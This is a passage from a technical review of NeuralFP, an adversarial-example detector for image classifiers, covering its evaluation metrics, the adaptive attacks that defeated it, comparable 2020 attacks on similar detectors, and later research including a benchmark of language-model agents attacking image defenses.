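The AUC-ROC also doesn't determine the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. Suppose 1% of real images score as more suspicious than every altered image, and the other 99% score as less suspicious than every altered image. The AUC-ROC is then 99%, but a threshold that rejects only 1% of real images catches no attacks. NeuralFP's 98.87% against CW-L2 could therefore, in principle, accompany a detection rate of zero at that false-alarm rate. Real detectors seldom behave this way, and a high enough AUC-ROC rules it out. A score of 99.91%, for example, guarantees that the detector catches at least 91% of altered images at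 a 1% false-alarm rate.

Carlini and Wagner asked developers of detectors to report at least the detection rate at 1% false alarms, and preferably the whole ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. Both versions of the NeuralFP paper plot these curves for the standard attacks, but the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 40% false alarms, so the useful range takes up only a small part of the plot at the left edge. Neither version gives figures for a working threshold. Other detector papers give such figures. *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection*, which describes an unrelated method despite the similar name, reports catching 93.6 to 98.7% of attacks on ImageNet at 1% false alarms. In *A Few Large Shifts*, setting the detector to 5% false alarms lowers accuracy on clean images from 92.49% to 88.70%. The unchanged accuracy reported for NeuralFP does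 not include this kind of loss.

An average over images is the wrong measure of security, since an attacker can pick the images that work. *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* notes that someone with a copy of a fixed detector that catches 99.9% of attacks can try a few thousand altered images in private and submit only the few that pass. A white-box attacker could do this to NeuralFP, because its fingerprints don't change after training. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) sets aside detectors for which only an AUC-ROC is reported, because that score alone gives no useful bound on how often an attacker can get a wrong answer past the detector.

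The choice of test images also matters. Discarding misclassified images removes about 15% of the CIFAR-10 sample (roughly 200 images) and about 9% of the MiniImagenet-20 sample, but a deployed system would receive such images too. The authors acknowledge in the 2018 paper that, for linear classifiers with exact matching, the fingerprints would flag misclassified real examples as fake. They report seeing less of this problem with deep networks and looser matching, but give no numbers. Rejecting an image that the network would have misclassified may well be useful, but it still adds to the rejections someone has to handle.

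The reported experiments also did not test NeuralFP on images with harmless noise. Carlini and colleagues note that in some settings a system is allowed to reject adversarial images but must still classify ordinary noisy ones correctly. NeuralFP learns its responses only around clean training images, so it might reject a slightly grainy photograph as readily as an adversarial image.

### Independent tests

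All of these NeuralFP scores come from the method's developers. They released their code, unlike the developers of seven of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner studied, so others could have checked the results. At least one group of students tried, choosing the paper for the *ICLR Reproducibility Challenge*, which asked participants to repeat the experiments in a paper submitted to ICLR 2019, a machine-learning conference, and judge whether its conclusions held up. The students' project page on GitHub describes how they picked the paper and where they ran their code, but gives no results. A search found no other replications and no comparison of NeuralFP with other detectors by an outside group.

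## The attack that defeated the method, and the 2020 tests of similar detectors

The unpublished attacks that Zheng mentioned in his December 2018 talk used PGD with 30,000 steps, unspecified "tweaks", and a weight γ on the fingerprint loss that decayed on a schedule. They lowered NeuralFP's AUC-ROC to 70% with a distortion limit of 0.25, and to less than 50% with a limit of 1.

With a limit of 1, the attacker can replace the image with a real photograph of something else, so successful attacks must exist, and that result mainly shows that the optimizer had begun to find them. The 70% score, at a limit of 0.25, is more informative. In the same talk, an ordinary PGD attack with that limit and 1,000 steps left the score at 99.71%, so the longer run, the changing weight and the tweaks together lowered it by nearly 30 points. But a change of a quarter of the brightness range is easy to see, and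 Zheng described the attacks as needing a lot of computation. His closing slide still listed NeuralFP as working very well in white-box settings.

### Weights that change during the attack

In an appendix to the 2019 revision, Dathathri and colleagues describe an attack that needs much smaller changes. It changes no pixel by more than 0.031, or about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, and lowers NeuralFP's AUC-ROC to about 0.5.

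An attacker who knows the fingerprints has to make the misclassification loss L_adv and the fingerprint loss L_fp small at once. When the authors looked closely at the earlier attacks, they saw both losses oscillate. A step that lowers one loss can raise the other, so with constant weights an optimizer can go back and forth without reaching an image for which both are low. The new attack instead resets the weights as it goes. It minimizes

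10^d · L_fp(x′, y′) + 0.1^d · L_adv(x′), where d = L_fp(x′, y′) − L_fp(x, y)

Here x is the original image, y is its true class, x′ is the altered image, and y′ is the class the network currently gives x′. The number d is how much the altered image's fingerprint loss exceeds the original's.

If d = 1, the altered image matches its fingerprints much worse than the real one does. The fingerprint loss then has a weight of 10 and the misclassification loss a weight of 0.1, so the optimizer works almost entirely on passing the fingerprint check. If d = 0, the two images match their fingerprints equally well and both weights are 1. If d falls to −0.5, the weights are about 0.3 and 3.2, and the optimizer works mainly on getting the image misclassified.

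This also suggests why the score ended up near 0.5. The attack pushes less hard to lower the fingerprint loss once the altered image matches its fingerprints as well as the original does. If every altered image reaches that point, the altered images have about the same range of suspicion scores as the real ones, and the detector does no better than chance.

The weights depend heavily on the scale of the fingerprint loss. An image that does not respond to the perturbations misses each of the usual targets by a squared distance of about 1.1. Averaging over 30 perturbations gives a loss of about 1.1 and weights of roughly 13 and 0.08. The revision instead defines the loss as a sum, which would be about 34 and would make the first weight more than 10³³. The attack probably used the average, but the appendix doesn't say so.

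The attack ran for 50,000 steps of gradient descent with a step size of 0.00001. With 30 perturbations, it required more than 1.5 million runs of the network per image, plus the gradient computations. This is far more computation than FGSM's single step, but it is feasible for the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network.

The appendix omits the dataset, the number of images and the fingerprint settings, and gives the result only as "about 0.5". The dataset was probably CIFAR-10, because 0.031 is a common limit for that dataset and the authors reused the attack in their grey-box and black-box tests on it. They report no such break for MNIST or MiniImagenet-20.

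### Matching the predicted class instead of the true one

The formulas also show that the new attack uses a different label in the fingerprint loss, a change the appendix doesn't discuss. The earlier white-box attacks used y*, which appears to be the true class, while the new attack uses the predicted class y′. If an attacker wants the network to label a bird "bus", the earlier attacks looked for an image with that label and the responses of a bird, while the new attack looks for one with the responses of a bus.

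NeuralFP accepts a match with any class, so either image would pass, but the second is probably easier to find. During training, the network learned to give the bus responses to the same images that it learned to label "bus". An attack that combines one class's label with another's responses has to separate a label from the responses that training paired with it, which may be part of the reason the two losses conflicted. The new attack only has to produce the label and responses that the network already gives for real buses.

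Dathathri and colleagues attribute the new attack's success to its changing weights. However, the attack also matched a different class and ran for 50,000 steps, compared with at most 1,000 for the CW-L2 attacks in the same appendix. They report no experiment that changes these one at a time, so it isn't clear which mattered most. Zheng's earlier results suggest that a changing weight helps, but those attacks also had more steps and other changes.

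### A narrower claim

The March 2018 abstract claims that detection works well "under various black- and whitebox threat models", which are grey-box and white-box in the 2019 revision's terms. The 2019 abstract claims protection only against black-box and grey-box attackers, so it drops the white-box claim, which was the strongest, and adds a weaker one about attackers who don't have the weights.

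The rest of the NeuralFP paper was not revised to reflect the attack that defeated the method. The appendix on white-box attacks still opens by describing NeuralFP as robust to the full range of adaptive attacks, with scores of 96 to 100%, and only then describes the successful attack. A reader who stops at the table of results would come away with the 2018 conclusion that NeuralFP is robust.

### The 2020 attacks on similar detectors

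The best-known tests of defenses from this period, reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), did not include NeuralFP. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen defenses and weakened all of them. They chose defenses accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, and the developers of all thirteen had claimed that their defenses withstood white-box attackers. Nearly all of these developers had tried adaptive attacks of their own, as NeuralFP's had, and had concluded from the failure of those attacks that their defenses were sound.

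Two of the thirteen resemble NeuralFP closely because they also perturb an input and look at how the output changes. *The Odds Are Odd* (Roth and colleagues, 2019) adds random noise to an image and measures the gap between the predicted class's logit and another class's. If the noise shrinks this gap too much on average, the detector rejects the image. With NeuralFP, a real image's output should change by a large, trained amount, whereas with this detector it should barely change.

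Suppose the threshold is 1. A real image has a lead of 5, which noise reduces to 4.5, so it passes. PGD pushes the classifier as far as it can toward a wrong label, and might produce a lead of 30 that noise reduces to 20. CW-L2 stops just past the decision boundary, so its lead might be only 0.1, and noise might turn it into a deficit of 3. The detector rejects both altered images because PGD makes the classifier far too confident and CW-L2 leaves the image too close to the boundary, but an attacker can avoid both problems.

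Roth and colleagues claimed a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 against attacks that change each pixel by up to 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues picked a real image from another class and altered the input until its logits matched that image's. They minimized

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

where z gives the logits and x_t is the real image. The classifier got every altered image wrong, and the detector caught only 17% of them, or 10% when it used ten kinds of noise. Tramèr and colleagues then added EOT, matching the logits on average over many samples of noise, and the detection rate fell to 0%. Roth and colleagues had already tried EOT, but with the usual PGD objective, which still produced leads that were too large.

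*Turning a Weakness into a Strength* (Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes the other similar detector, which makes two checks. Random noise should not change the classifier's output much, and an attack should be able to change the label within a certain number of steps. The second check treats vulnerability to attack as a sign that an image is real, because ordinary images are vulnerable. An altered image may fail one check by passing the other, since it must be far enough from the decision boundary to withstand noise but close enough for an attack to change its label quickly.

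To test their detector, Hu and colleagues combined four losses: one for the wrong label, one for stability under noise, and two to keep the image easy to change. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the first loss would dominate and the others would barely affect the result. They also found that the code's PGD implementation left out the sign operation, so its steps could become tiny when the classifier was confident.

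Their own attack used 100 PGD steps to make an image that the classifier labeled wrongly with high confidence, then searched along the straight line between that image and the original for a point that passed both checks. It did not combine any losses. The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with no detections on either dataset.

Another of the thirteen, *Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* (2020), is less similar to NeuralFP but shows why an attack's choice of class matters. It has a separate detector for each class, and one version checks an image only with the detector for the predicted class. Its developers' attack raised the highest score among all the wrong classes' detectors, but that score might not come from the detector for the predicted class. Tramèr and colleagues chose a wrong class, made the classifier predict it, and then raised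 only that class's detector score. They repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result. With 5% false alarms, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%, so this defense kept some of its robustness.

### What carries over to NeuralFP

The failed white-box tests of NeuralFP had the same weakness as Hu and colleagues' test: they used a sum of losses, which can make a detector look strong if it is poorly balanced. Dathathri and colleagues fixed the balance with a more complicated attack. Tramèr and colleagues recommend simpler attacks, and their method for *Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* would be easy to adapt to NeuralFP. An attacker could choose a target class, make the model predict it, and then reduce only that class's fingerprint loss. Fixing the target would also avoid a possible inefficiency in the 2019 attack, where the predicted class can change during the run and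 make earlier progress useless. The adapted attack might need far fewer than 50,000 steps, but the NeuralFP papers don't report trying it.

The detection rates from the 2020 tests don't apply to NeuralFP. Both detectors tested rely on how an ordinary classifier reacts to random noise, and an attacker can draw noise from the same distribution. NeuralFP relies on trained responses to particular perturbations that a grey-box attacker doesn't have. The EOT attack that succeeded against *The Odds Are Odd* could average over noise like the detector's own, but averaging over newly drawn fingerprints may reveal little about the secret ones.

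The 2020 results weaken the evidence from NeuralFP's near-perfect score against EOT. EOT also failed against *The Odds Are Odd* until Tramèr and colleagues changed the objective. Dathathri and colleagues tested only one objective, so their result doesn't rule out a successful attack with a better one. Transfer attacks are not a strong test either. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best ones typically succeed less than half the time, and that a substitute network with the same architecture can differ a lot internally from the network under attack.

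A more promising grey-box attack would match internal features, which Tramèr and colleagues found effective against many detectors. The attacker would alter an image of a bird until its activations at some inner layer matched those of a real bus image. This requires the model's weights but not the fingerprints. If the match were close enough, the secret perturbations might change the model's output in nearly the same way for both images, and the detector would accept the altered bird. The attack could also fail, because images whose activations match may no longer match once the perturbations are added. The revision's grey-box tests don't include this attack.

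### Why strong detection claims deserve suspicion

Tramèr's 2021 paper *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* proves that anyone with a detector that is robust to changes of size ε can build a classifier that is robust to changes of size ε/2. The classifier may be too slow to use, but it needs no extra training data. This result helps to judge white-box claims like NeuralFP's from 2018.

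Suppose an attacker has changed a real image x by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the altered image, the classifier uses the label that comes with it. If not, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of the altered image for an input that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because x itself is that close. Any input it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and a robust detector accepts nothing within that distance that has the wrong label, so the label must be correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

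The search is intractable for a deep network, so this is useful as a plausibility check rather than a practical defense. The check relies on the fact that Tramèr knew of no way to make classifiers more robust just by using more computation. He applied it to 14 published detectors, not including NeuralFP, and found that 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. LID's results on MNIST, for example, implied 99% accuracy at a distance where the best classifier reached 72%. The check doesn't catch every bad claim. *The Odds Are Odd* implied 66% accuracy where the best classifier reached 79%, so its claim looked plausible, but the 2020 attack had already defeated it.

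NeuralFP's white-box claim fails this check. Against BIM-b with the fingerprint loss added, its reported AUC-ROC on CIFAR-10 was 99.92% for changes of up to 0.05 per pixel. At that score, some threshold exists where the rates of false alarms and missed attacks add up to no more than 4%. With 85% accuracy on ordinary images, about 81% of images would be classified correctly and safe from attack. Tramèr's construction would turn NeuralFP into a classifier with about 81% accuracy against changes of 0.025, or 6.4/255. The best classifier in his comparison had 79% accuracy against changes of only 4/255, and 59% against 10/255. Either NeuralFP had led to a breakthrough in robust classification or the modified BIM-b attack was too weak, and the 2019 attack supports the second explanation.

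The theorem doesn't settle the grey-box claim, because it covers every misclassified input that passes the detector, whether or not an attacker could find it. Keeping the fingerprints secret doesn't change that result. The remaining argument for NeuralFP is that such inputs exist but are hard to find without the fingerprints.

### Later work

*Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection*, a similarly named 2024 paper, tries to protect against attackers who know the whole system by choosing its checks at random for each input. Each check, or "fingerprint", is the average of 50 activations from the network's last layers. The defender collects many fingerprints that separate real images from attacked ones. An attacker who knows the whole collection still doesn't know which few the detector will use on a given image.

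Fisher, Shahar and Resheff tested their method only on standard attacks. They didn't try an attack that averages over the collection of fingerprints, although Tramèr and colleagues had used averaging to defeat the random noise in *The Odds Are Odd*. Their main results also use the best 20 of 100,000 sampled fingerprints, so the results don't measure how well a random draw from a large collection would do. The paper doesn't test or cite NeuralFP. Drawing a random subset of NeuralFP's own perturbations for each input would probably not help against a white-box attacker, since the 2019 attack already works on the whole set at once.

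Researchers have since begun testing image defenses with AI systems. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, gave language-model agents the paper and code for a defense and asked them to produce adversarial images that defeat it. The best agent succeeded on 21% of 51 real implementations. A different agent defeated 75% of 24 versions rewritten for teaching, but only 13% of the real ones. These figures are from March 2025 and are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

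It is unclear whether NeuralFP is among the 51. The benchmark includes only defenses whose public code the researchers could still run, which excluded most of the candidates. The researchers also warn that a successful attack on one of their implementations doesn't prove that the defense itself is broken, because they may have simplified it or chosen poor settings. NeuralFP's code is public, though, and an agent of this kind could try the feature-matching attack and the simpler targeted attack.
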